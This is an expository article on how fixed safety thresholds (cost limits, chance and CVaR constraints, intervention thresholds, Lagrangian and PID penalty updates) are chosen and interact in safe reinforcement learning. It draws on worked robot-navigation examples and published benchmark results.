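# How fixed safety thresholds are chosen for learned agents in games and control systems

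## What a fixed safety threshold is

A fixed safety threshold is a number that separates acceptable from unacceptable danger in what a learned agent does. Somebody chooses it beforehand, and it doesn't change while the agent learns. It might be a speed limit, a cap on collisions, or a predicted risk above which a brake engages. The agent is a computer program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well. Researchers have used this method to produce game players, walking robots and controllers for machinery, and they do most of the training in simulators, where a crash causes no physical damage.

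### A robot among marked zones

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later rebuilt and extended it. One of the tasks is simple enough to introduce all the terms. A small robot that can turn and drive is supposed to reach a goal on a flat floor without driving through eight circles that mark hazardous zones. When it arrives, the goal moves to a new place. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal*, everything starts at a random position in a square three units on a side.

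The agent is the learning program that drives the robot. The state is the whole situation at one moment: where the robot, the goal and the zones are, and how the robot is moving. An action is one command to the motors. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and training means changing that rule. An episode is one complete run of the task, here 1,000 steps.

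At every step the agent receives a reward, which is positive if the robot has moved closer to the goal and negative if it has moved away, with a bonus for arriving. The sum over the episode is the return. The simulator separately tracks the cost, which goes up when something unsafe happens. In the basic version of the task, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, adds 1 to the cost for each step the robot spends in a zone. The zones are not physical, so the robot can cross them. Crossing one is often the shortest way to the goal, which gives an agent that learns from reward alone an incentive to do so.

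### Four numbers that somebody has to fix

The hazard criterion is the limit that determines whether a single state or action counts as unsafe, and a person has to set it before anyone can call this robot safe or unsafe. For the robot, it is a distance. The code of OmniSafe, a software library for this kind of training, gives each zone a radius of 0.2, so the robot is in danger when it is within 0.2 units of a zone's centre. In other tasks the limit is a speed or, in a chemical plant, a temperature. The designer also chooses what to leave out. This task has a fragile vase on the floor, and Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* shows the line of code in which the designer declares it unconstrained, so knocking it about doesn't count as unsafe.

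The cost limit, written d, sets how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate. It is the largest cost a policy may incur, usually on average per episode. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in all their constrained runs. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot may therefore spend 2.5% of its time in the zones.

An intervention threshold, by contrast, applies while the robot is moving. It is the level of predicted danger at which the system penalises, blocks or replaces an action. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a factory arm that shuts down whenever a human gets too close. The marked-zone task has no such device, so the example and value here are invented. Suppose a second program estimates the chance that the robot will enter a zone within the next ten steps, and a shield, a component that can overrule the policy, brakes the robot whenever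 the estimate exceeds 0.2.

Finally, the acceptance criterion is the rule that determines whether the finished agent passes a safety test. For the robot, it could be an average cost of no more than 25 over 100 fresh episodes (the 100 is again invented). Choosing this criterion is a separate decision from choosing the cost limit, even when both are 25, because a measured average varies by chance. An agent whose true average was exactly 25 would fail this test about half the time, so a designer who wanted better odds would have to train to a lower limit or use a more lenient test.

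How a safety threshold is applied matters as much as its value. Ray and colleagues propose ranking every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) adopts the same rule. In Ray and colleagues' tests, averaged over eighteen tasks, a training method called CPO kept 78% of the return of an agent trained without any limit, while another, PPO-Lagrangian, kept only 24%. PPO-Lagrangian still ranks higher under the rule, because it roughly met the limit and CPO went well over it. Ray and colleagues accept an average violation "within noise of zero" as meeting the limit, but they don't specify how large the noise is.

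### How one number undoes another

People tend to discuss these numbers one at a time, which is risky, because each gets its meaning from the others.

A cautious designer might widen the circles' radius from 0.2 to 0.3 to leave a margin between the boundary and the harm it guards against. This can put a robot over its cost limit even if it follows the same path as before. For example, a robot might cover 0.02 units per step and pass one zone 0.1 from the centre and another 0.25 from the centre. Under the old radius, it spends about 17 steps inside the first circle and none inside the second, for a cost of 17, which is comfortably within a limit of 25. Under the new radius, it spends about 28 steps inside the first and about 17 inside the second, for a cost of 45, which is far over the limit.

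Retraining with the cost limit d still at 25 would then give a more cautious robot, because the eight circles now cover up to a quarter of the square, up from at most a ninth, and leave much less room to drive around them. If the designer instead raises d to 45 so that the old agents still pass, the wider circles don't make the robot any more cautious on this path.

What a limit permits also depends on how the cost is counted. Ray and colleagues count a flat 1 for each step in these zones, while Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* page describes a graded cost, proportional to how far inside the circle the robot is. With a multiplier of 1 and a radius of 0.2, the graded cost never exceeds 0.2 per step. A limit of 25 would then permit at least 125 steps in the zones per episode, compared with 25 under the flat cost. Copying "d = 25" from one paper to another therefore doesn't reproduce the same safety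 requirement unless the cost functions match.

If the shield brakes the robot at the slightest predicted risk, the robot hardly moves, its cost stays near zero, and the cost limit has no effect. Worse, if the robot has already slid into a zone when the shield brakes it, and being there keeps the predicted risk high, the robot stays stuck and collects a cost of 1 at every step until the episode ends.

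### The standard model

Most of the research on safe reinforcement learning puts return, cost and limit together in a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. For the robot the problem is to choose a policy π so as to

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, T is the length of the episode, and E is the expected value, meaning the average over many episodes under that policy. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. The best policy is the feasible one with the highest expected return, and a policy that earns more but overshoots d is no solution at all.

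The threshold's name and symbol vary between papers. *SGPC* (2026) calls d "the safety threshold or the cost limit", *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses κ, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses ξ. The survey also describes the special case that fits the robot, in which the designer lists unsafe states and the cost is the number of steps spent in them.

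Only one of the four numbers is visible in the formula. The hazard criterion is inside c, where it is easy to miss, and the intervention threshold and the acceptance criterion do not appear. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives an example from process control that separates the hazard criterion from the limit. A maximum temperature marks the unsafe region, and a separate threshold caps the expected cost of entering it. The survey warns that this limit applies to the average, so it does not forbid any individual violation. The same is true for the robot. If it touches no zones in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps in zones in the tenth, its average cost is 25, which is within the limit.

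### Why a limit and not a penalty

An older, simpler way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time it happens. OpenAI illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under the older method, the designer fixes the fine in advance, so reckless driving may still be profitable if trips pay well enough. Under a limit, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

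Ray and colleagues call the limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person chooses and the agent does not learn. A penalty is also such a setting, but they prefer a limit mainly because nobody can compute in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Someone who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per episode can set the limit to 25. To find the penalty that produces 25, they would need to know how much return the short cuts are worth, which they find out by training an agent. A penalty that is too small gives an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty takes no account of safety during training, even if the final agent is safe.

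*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of guessed penalties in a small game at the studio Ubisoft. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time, and not running out of energy 99% of the time. The researchers gave each requirement a penalty and tried seven sizes for each, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With the marker alone, all seven penalties met the requirement. With marker and lava together, two of the 49 combinations gave an agent that met both requirements and also played well. With all three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid would probably have found something, and Roy and colleagues grant that an expert would search more cleverly than a grid. Still, each try is a full training run, and each added requirement multiplies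 the number of tries.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits over fixed penalties in neural networks generally, and they show that sometimes no penalty gives the right answer. Suppose the task is to make cos x as small as possible, with x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is 30 degrees. A penalty method would instead minimise cos x + c·sin x, where c is the penalty. For every c below 1 the minimum is at 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and for every c above 1 it is at 0 degrees, which stays further below the limit than necessary. No value of c gives 30 degrees. The example is contrived, and the simplest method for enforcing a limit also fails to settle on 30 degrees without some damping, but it shows that raising a penalty gradually need not make behaviour gradually safer.

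Their other argument is that a limit is more honest because others can check it, and this may be the more important argument for anyone who has to defend a number. Others can see when a developer relaxes a limit from 25 to 40, whereas lowering a penalty to get the same loss of safety looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit some problems better than limits do. If a quantity should be discouraged but has no clear point at which it becomes unacceptable, a limit imposes a sharper cutoff than the problem has. Ray and colleagues assume that safety usually does have a saturation point, below which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit belongs there. This assumption seems inconsistent with their own scoring, which ranks agents that meet the limit partly by how little cost they accumulated over training. It is even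 less plausible for collisions, since twenty are surely better than twenty-five.

A limit is therefore better than a penalty, at least where there is a real requirement, but the designer still has to choose a number, which is now the limit itself. Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the designer. Roy and colleagues admit that intuition alone is a poor guide to it, and suggest counting unsafe steps as a share of all steps, so that the limit is a rate. This makes a limit of 2.5% easier to understand, but people still need another way to judge whether 2.5% is too much.

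The robot's circles are painted on a simulated floor and no one gets hurt, so nothing could show whether a limit of 25 is the right one. The limit can still be useful there if it separates capable training methods from weak ones. On a street or in a chemical plant, the limit has to keep actual harm to a level people accept, and a number that works well for comparing training methods may be useless for that.

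## Limits on averages, on probabilities and on worst cases

Ray and colleagues' limit of 25 applies to an average. A designer could instead limit the chance that an episode exceeds 25, hold the average of the worst episodes to 25, or hold every episode to 25. Each choice makes a different policy the best one, and an invented example shows how much those policies can differ.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The safe route gives a return of 5 and a cost of 0. The risky route gives a return of 10 and a cost of 50, because the robot spends 50 steps inside hazardous zones. The policy sets only the probability p of taking the risky route, so its expected return is 5 + 5p and its expected cost is 50p. The total cost of one episode is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T.

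### Two routes under four limits

The standard model limits the expected total cost:

E[C] ≤ 25

The average cost, 50p, can be at most 25, so the best policy takes the risky route half the time, for a return of 7.5. Its average cost meets the limit exactly, but half of its episodes have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 50, twice the limit.

A chance constraint limits how often a bad episode may happen:

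P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1

The designer now has to choose both the cost that makes an episode bad and the share of episodes that may be bad. The robot can take the risky route 10% of the time, which gives a return of 5.5.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. A limit on the worst tenth is

CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25, where CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

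If the robot takes the risky route in 5 episodes out of 100, the ten worst episodes are those five and five safe ones, and their mean cost is 25. The limit therefore allows the robot to take the risky route 5% of the time, and the return is 5.25.

The strictest version has to hold in every episode that can occur:

P(C ≤ 25) = 1

This rules out the risky route and leaves a return of 5. A designer can also apply such a limit to each step, as P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t, but a limit of 25 would then have no effect. Since c_t is 1 for each step in a zone, any ξ below 1 rules out the risky route and any ξ of 1 or more always allows it.

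| What the limit applies to | Formula | Share of risky episodes | Expected return | Share if the risky route cost 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average episode | E[C] ≤ 25 | 50% | 7.5 | 5% |
| Chance of a bad episode | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.1 | 10% | 5.5 | 10% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25 | 5% | 5.25 | 0.5% |
| Every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | 0% | 5 | 0% |

The last column shows that the order of strictness depends on the cost of the risky route. When the route costs 50, the average limit is much looser than the chance constraint. When it costs 500, the average limit is stricter, because the chance constraint doesn't depend on how far an episode's cost goes over 25. A chance constraint alone is therefore a poor choice wherever some accidents are far worse than others.

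CVaR does respond to severity, but it is easy to define incorrectly. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines it as the mean of all outcomes at or above the value at risk, the cost that marks off the worst α of outcomes. This works when costs vary smoothly, but in the two-route example, with 5% risky episodes, the value at risk is 0. The definition therefore averages every episode and gives 2.5 for the worst tenth instead of 25. A designer who used it would let the robot take the risky route twice as often as intended.

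The symbol α is also easy to misread because papers define it differently. Eckel and colleagues use it for the size of the bad fraction, while others use it for the remainder, so "CVaR at 0.9" can refer to the worst 90% of episodes or the worst 10%. In the example, capping the mean at 25 allows the risky route 45% of the time under the first reading and 5% under the second.

Whether a trained agent passes can also depend on which quantity is limited. Eckel and colleagues trained agents with the method CPO on one of their small navigation tasks, with a limit of 5. The agents' average cost was 4.94, which would pass. They would fail if the limit applied to the CVaR, here the mean cost of the worst half of episodes, which was 6.35.

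### Using one kind of limit to guarantee another

Averages are the easiest quantity to train on, because the expected cost has the same form as the expected return. Designers who want a different guarantee can often get it by setting a much lower limit on the average. Wachi and colleagues, whose survey sets out seven kinds of constraint, give the main inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

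Someone who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation can therefore cap the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.01. This cap guarantees the requirement but can be stricter than necessary. The risky route has 50 unsafe steps, so the cap allows it once in 5,000 episodes, although the requirement itself would allow it once in 100. At benchmark values the inequality is useless, since an expected count of 25 only limits the probability to at most 25, and no probability exceeds 1.

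A similar argument works for the other limits in the table. Costs are never negative, so the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes can't be more than ten times the overall mean. An average of at most 2.5 therefore guarantees that CVaR₀.₁ is at most 25, which guarantees that no more than a tenth of episodes cost more than 25. This holds for any task and any distribution of costs, but the stricter limit reduces the agent's return.

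Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on the total cost of every episode into a limit on each step. The system starts with an allowance of 25, subtracts the cost of each step, and requires the next step to cost no more than what remains. After 20 unsafe steps, for instance, the robot has 5 left. The policy needs the remaining allowance as part of its state, because the right action in a given place now depends on how much the robot has already used. Wachi and colleagues consider a limit on each step easier to handle than one on the total, both in theory and in experiments. It is also more flexible, since it can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

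They add that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually give safer behaviour and lower returns than constraints on averages, and that the choice should depend on the level of safety the problem needs. This is true but too general to help a designer much. The two-route example suggests a more specific question, whether one episode with a cost of 50 is as bad as two with a cost of 25. If so, limiting the average is reasonable, but if the single episode is much worse, the average doesn't show the difference.

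### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The best policy under the average limit picks its route at random. A problem with finitely many states and actions and no limit always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but adding a limit can make it necessary to randomise. Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, e-book 2021) has a section on how much randomising is needed.

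The reason is visible on a graph with each policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. The safe route is at (0, 5) and the risky one at (50, 10). Choosing between them by tossing a coin, fair or biased, gives the points on the straight line that joins them. A cost limit of 25 crosses this line at its midpoint, (25, 7.5), which neither route reaches alone. With more routes, the achievable points fill a polygon whose corners are policies without randomness, and a limit will usually cross an edge between two corners.

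The best policy needs little randomness. For limits on long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) proves that a policy subject to K limits needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves the corresponding result for discounted totals, in which later rewards and costs count for less. With one limit, the best policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state and follows a fixed rule everywhere else.

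A linear programme can find the best policy, using one unknown for each pair of state and action to represent how often the policy takes that action in that state. The programme has one equation per state, plus one for the limit, and it always has a best solution with no more non-zero unknowns than equations. Each state that the policy visits needs one non-zero unknown, which leaves one for a second action in a single state.

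The robot could also toss its coin before setting out. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result by Feinberg and Rothblum that if a problem eventually ends and has W limits, at least one optimal solution chooses once at random, at the start, among W + 1 fixed policies, each of which differs from the next in exactly one state. In the robot example, the two policies are "always safe" and "always risky".

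Randomising between a safe route and a dangerous one is harmless in a simulator but harder to defend on a street, where an engineer would have to explain why the car takes the dangerous route on about half its trips. It can also make a policy behave differently in testing than in training. If a tester switches off the policy's randomness to get repeatable results, a robot that averaged 25 in training will take the same route every time and score either 0 or 50.

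A designer who doesn't want the coin toss can restrict the search to policies without randomness. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds the best such policy within the limit or reports that none exists. In the example, that policy would take the safe route, and the return would fall from 7.5 to 5.

Alternatively, the limit can apply throughout the episode, not just at the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies this rule for agents that observe only part of the state. Once the robot has turned on to the risky route, its expected remaining cost is 50, above the limit of 25, so no acceptable policy can take that turn. The paper proves that under such a rule some optimal policy is deterministic. Any random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and here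 each of those must meet the limit by itself, so the best of them does at least as well as the mixture. This argument fails under the ordinary average limit, because a mixture can include a risky policy as long as a safe one balances it.

### The same 25 with and without discounting

Papers also differ in how they add up the cost. Many put the limit on a discounted sum, in which each step counts for slightly less than the one before:

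E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here γ is the discount factor, a little below 1 and commonly 0.99. With that value, the weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the robot incurs cost at a constant rate, a discounted limit of 25 therefore allows 0.25 per step, or one unsafe step in four. A limit of 25 on the plain sum over 1,000 steps is ten times stricter, allowing 0.025 per step, or one unsafe step in forty.

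The gap is wider when the costs come late, because the weight has fallen to about 0.24 by step 140. A robot that stays out of the zones for its first 140 steps and then spends the remaining 860 inside them has a discounted cost of about 24.5, which is within the limit, but a plain cost of 860. A late collision does as much damage as an early one, though discounting may be fair for money or rewards that lose value with delay.

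The difference between discounted and undiscounted cost matters more because some papers use both. Eckel and colleagues define the constraint on discounted cost but report the plain sum per episode, as do Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent could meet the limit on discounted cost and still exceed it on the plain sum, even if training worked correctly. A cost limit is therefore incomplete without its discount factor and, for a plain sum, the length of the episode.

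Discounting reward and cost at different rates also changes the form of the best policy. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that the policy may then have to vary over time and randomise up to some step, after which it follows a fixed rule.

### Survival in place of a budget

A limit on total cost lets an agent incur high costs at some moments if it keeps them low at others. Milosevic and colleagues argue that many physical limits don't allow this. One of their tasks is to make a simulated human body with up to 90 muscles walk naturally, with limits that include a foot force of 1.3 times body weight. Exceeding that force means the walking has deteriorated at that moment, even if the forces on earlier steps were low.

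Their alternative, stochastic decision horizons, makes each violation shorten the future that counts. A step with cost c multiplies the reward for that step, and for everything after it, by

α = e^(−λc)

where λ sets the severity. With λ = 0.9, which they use in the later part of training on Safety-Gymnasium, a step with cost 1 leaves about 41% of the reward from then on. One can think of α as the probability that the agent survives the step, although the simulated robot carries on regardless. The limit then requires the probability of surviving to a randomly chosen moment to be at least some level ρ. No action is forbidden, and Milosevic and colleagues say plainly that the method gives no guarantee for individual steps.

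To test this on tasks that come with a budget, they had to convert the budget d into a per-step threshold, and they used

d(1 − γ)

This is the constant-rate calculation from above, which gives 0.25 for d = 25 and γ = 0.99. But they describe the benchmark's 25 as a mean cost per episode. If that cost is an undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps, the matching threshold is 0.025, a tenth of theirs. The error may matter little in tasks where each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, because both thresholds fall between those values and so separate the same steps.

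The conversion has a more basic problem, as Milosevic and colleagues themselves prove. Suppose the budget is 1, and the robot arrives at a doorway having spent either 0 or 1. Going through costs 1, so the robot stays within budget only if it has spent nothing. But a rule based only on the current state and action must either allow the move in both cases or forbid it in both. The running balance that Wachi and colleagues describe would solve this, but it would make the state larger.

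They also prove that the same survival probability is compatible with almost any average cost. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of one violation at the start and none afterwards. If the violation has a cost of 10, survival is about 90% and the average cost is 1. If it has a cost of 1,000, survival is still about 90% but the average cost is 100. Once an agent has almost certainly "died", further cost barely changes its survival probability, so the survival limit, like the chance constraint, is insensitive to severity.

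In the special case where the chance of accumulating a cost of more than b falls off exponentially, as e^(−b/τ), a limit on the expected discounted cost is also a limit on the survival probability. The expected discounted cost is then τ, and the survival probability is 1/(1 + λτ). At λ = 0.9, a discounted cost limit of 25 corresponds to a survival probability of only 4.3%.

Milosevic and colleagues checked eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks against this condition and found that two running robots with speed limits, Ant and HalfCheetah, came closest to meeting it. (For a third, Hopper, they report a mismatch in the text but a match in the table.) After a million training steps, one of their two methods, AS-SAC, had average costs of 0.4 on Ant and 0.2 on HalfCheetah, with returns of 2,779 and 2,608. CPO had average costs of about 20 and 18, with returns of 1,522 and 1,163. AS-SAC's results are good,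 but its costs were so far below the limit of 25 that it seems to have enforced a much stricter one, and happened to get higher returns anyway.

On CarButton, where a car has to press buttons among hazards, both of their methods had costs above 300, while CPO's was 41. On PointGoal, a marked-zone task like the one at the start of the report, both methods had costs near 60. They report that none of the methods they compared met the limit on either task in a million steps, so part of the problem is that the tasks are hard. After three million steps, AS-SAC met the limit on PointGoal, with a cost of 23.3 and a return of 18.1. On CarButton, its cost fell to 4.0 but its return was −1.6, so the car was safe mainly because it had stopped making progress on the task.

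Changing λ doesn't let a designer set the cost directly either. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, AS-SAC had a cost of 975 with λ fixed at 0.005 and 2.2 with λ fixed at 0.05. Some value in between may give a cost of 25, but finding it would take the same trial and error as finding the right penalty.

### Long violations and scattered ones

None of these limits on total cost distinguishes a robot that spends 50 steps in one zone from a robot that clips the edges of many zones for 50 steps in all. A per-step limit doesn't either. Eckel and colleagues think the long stay is worse, and they propose a measure that shows the difference, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

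EMCC = E[ the highest value in a batch of episodes of (longest unbroken run of unsafe steps ÷ length of episode) ]

In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest run is 8 steps in one and 3 in the other. They use the measure to judge how safely an agent explores while learning, so they calculate it separately for each third of training and average only the highest tenth of the batch values.

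They compared five training methods on seven tasks. In the hardest version of their own task, the agent has to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. There, CPO and a CVaR-based method called WCSAC both violated the constraint in 11% of training steps. CPO's EMCC fell from 0.47 in the first third of training to 0.20 in the last, while WCSAC's stayed between 0.50 and 0.57. So at its worst, WCSAC still spent half an episode at a stretch inside the circle, which can't be seen from the overall violation rate.

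The measure also corrects for episodes that end early. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, the method TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs per episode than SAC-LB early in training, but largely because its robot kept falling over and ending the episode. Its violations lasted for a larger share of the episode, with an EMCC of 0.85 against 0.76 for SAC-LB.

A low EMCC doesn't mean that an agent is safe. On three of the four circle tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training, at around 0.2, but its agents went straight through the forbidden area, with a cost of about 9 against a limit of 5. Their EMCC was low because they took the shortest way across, and nine steps out of fifty is 0.18. Eckel and colleagues recognise this and advise reading EMCC together with the average cost.

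The comparison also has a flaw that they don't discuss. EMCC takes the highest value in each batch, and their batches contain ten or twenty episodes for CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian but only one for the other three methods. The worst of twenty episodes tends to look worse than a single episode, even if the agents behave identically. This doesn't undermine the result for CPO and WCSAC, since CPO scored better even with larger batches. But it casts doubt on a result from a Safety-Gymnasium task, where SAC-Lagrangian scored 0.21 late in training and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.58, although SAC-Lagrangian spent about twice as large a share of its training steps in violation.

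Whether one long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the harm. For an overheating motor, the long one is almost certainly worse because heat builds up. Ten separate seconds over the limit may do no damage, while ten in a row may burn out the winding. For a robot that bumps into people, ten separate bumps are probably worse than one long one.

Other researchers do not seem to have adopted the measure. Milosevic and colleagues, working on some of the same tasks two years later, report average return and average cost. Eckel and colleagues use EMCC only to compare agents, and leave training an agent to keep it low for future work. Until that is done, a designer worried about overheating can change the cost, for example by setting it to 0 for each of the first five seconds above the temperature limit and 1 for every second after that, and then limit the total in the usual way.

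## How a limit acts during training

The Lagrangian method, used in PPO-Lagrangian, is the usual way to hold an agent to a limit d on average cost. The training program keeps adjusting the penalty for unsafe steps until the agent's average cost comes down to d.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

Each round of training begins with a batch of episodes, whose cost the program averages and compares with d. If the average is above d, the program raises the Lagrange multiplier λ, and if it is below, the program lowers it. Then it retrains the agent to maximise return − λ × cost, and the next round begins. The rule for changing λ is

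λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

where η, the step size, sets how strongly λ reacts. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe steps. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

For the two-route robot, the safe route scores 5 after the penalty and the risky one scores 10 − 50λ, so the two are equal at λ = 0.1. An agent that maximises this score takes the risky route when λ is below 0.1 and the safe route when it is above. With d = 25 and η = 0.0016, the rule changes λ by 0.0016 × 25 = 0.04 each round, up after the risky route and down after the safe one.

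| Round | λ | Worth of the risky route | Route taken | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | risky | 50 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 8 | risky | 50 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 6 | risky | 50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 4 | safe | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 6 | risky | 50 | 0.12 |

From here λ alternates between 0.12 and 0.08 for as long as training continues. Over these rounds the cost averages 25 and the return averages 7.5, which is the best possible result under the average limit. But no single policy has a cost of 25. If the designer keeps the policy from round 4, the robot always takes the safe route, and with the policy from round 5 it always takes the risky route, at twice the cost limit.

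The step size η also affects the first few rounds. Until λ falls back to zero, it equals η times the total overspend so far, so it can reach 0.1 only after the agent has overspent by 0.1/η, or 62.5. (In the table, the agent is 75 over by the end of round 3.) A step size ten times smaller would keep λ closer to 0.1 in the long run, but the agent would have to overspend by 625 before λ got there. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that proofs of convergence have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, which may mean many unsafe rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

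### Oscillation and the PID correction

A neural network changes only a little in each round, so its behaviour lags behind λ. Suppose the robot's route depends on the value λ had two rounds earlier. Then λ rises to 0.20 before the robot switches to the safe route, and falls to 0 before it switches back. The robot alternates between five rounds on the risky route and five on the safe one. Its average cost is still 25, so a designer who looked only at the average over training would see nothing wrong.

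Stooke and colleagues saw cost overshoot the limit or oscillate around it in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. The peaks of λ came about a quarter of a cycle after the peaks in cost, a pattern that control engineers associate with a badly tuned integral controller, meaning one that reacts to the accumulated error. The Lagrangian rule is such a controller, because λ is a running total of past overspending. Stooke and colleagues therefore add the other two terms of a standard proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller:

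λ = max(0, K_P(cost − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, cost − previous cost))

I is the running total of cost − d, with a minimum of zero. The proportional term, with strength K_P, responds to the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit, before the total has built up. The derivative term, with strength K_D, responds to a rise in cost since the last round, even if the cost is still under the limit, but not to a fall. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives essentially the original method.

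In the lagging example, adding a proportional term of K_P = 0.0032 to the original K_I = 0.0016 shortens the cycle from ten rounds to six, with three risky rounds in a row. The proportional term can't remove the cycle, because this agent can only take one route or the other.

The correction worked better on simulated robots, which have many intermediate behaviours. On a task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the return fell, apparently because λ swung between extremes and left the agent little chance to learn the task. The derivative term prevented overshoot at a limit of 200 and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. On a physical system, this slower approach would give whoever is monitoring the training more time to intervene.

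The right settings also depend on the scale of the reward. If the two routes returned 50 and 100, the robot would not change route until λ reached 1, which would take about 25 rounds with the same η, up from three. Two designers can therefore choose the same d and get very different amounts of unsafe behaviour during training. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. On PointGoal1, with a limit of 25, learning was then almost identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

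Oscillation remains a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability "a broadly recognized challenge" even for methods with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The classic and PID rules are special cases of this controller, which the paper tests only in simulation.

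Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, examine how the multiplier λ is chosen. With the policy held fixed, the penalty λ(cost − d) is linear in λ, so it is greatest at the largest allowed λ when the cost exceeds the budget d, and at λ = 0 when the cost is below it. An exact solution therefore jumps between these two extremes, even when entropy regularisation makes the policy more random. Their alternative finds λ by numerical search and avoids these jumps, and they report that it met the cost budget in all six of their settings.

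### What the zero-duality-gap theorem guarantees

The Lagrangian method replaces a problem with a limit by a series of problems with penalties, and it isn't obvious that the two have the same answer. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that, in one sense, they do. For each λ, let

D(λ) = the maximum over all policies of { return − λ(cost − d) }

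A policy that meets the limit has cost − d at or below zero, so the second term can only add to its score. D(λ) is therefore never less than the best return within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and that best return. For the two-route robot,

D(λ) = max(5 + 25λ, 10 − 25λ)

which is smallest at λ = 0.1, where it equals 7.5. The best return within the limit is also 7.5, so the gap is zero.

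The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, a third visits states and takes actions with the blended frequencies of the first two, so its return and cost lie on the straight line between theirs. This generalizes the coin toss from the previous section. If the designer forbids the coin toss, the best return within the limit drops to 5 while the smallest D(λ) stays at 7.5, leaving a gap of 2.5.

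The theorem requires that rewards and costs be bounded and that some policy have a cost strictly below the limit. A limit of zero fails the second condition because no policy can have a negative cost, so the theorem doesn't cover a designer who wants no collisions at all. Setting d = 0 also means that cost − d in the update rule is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall, and a single accident late in training permanently raises the penalty.

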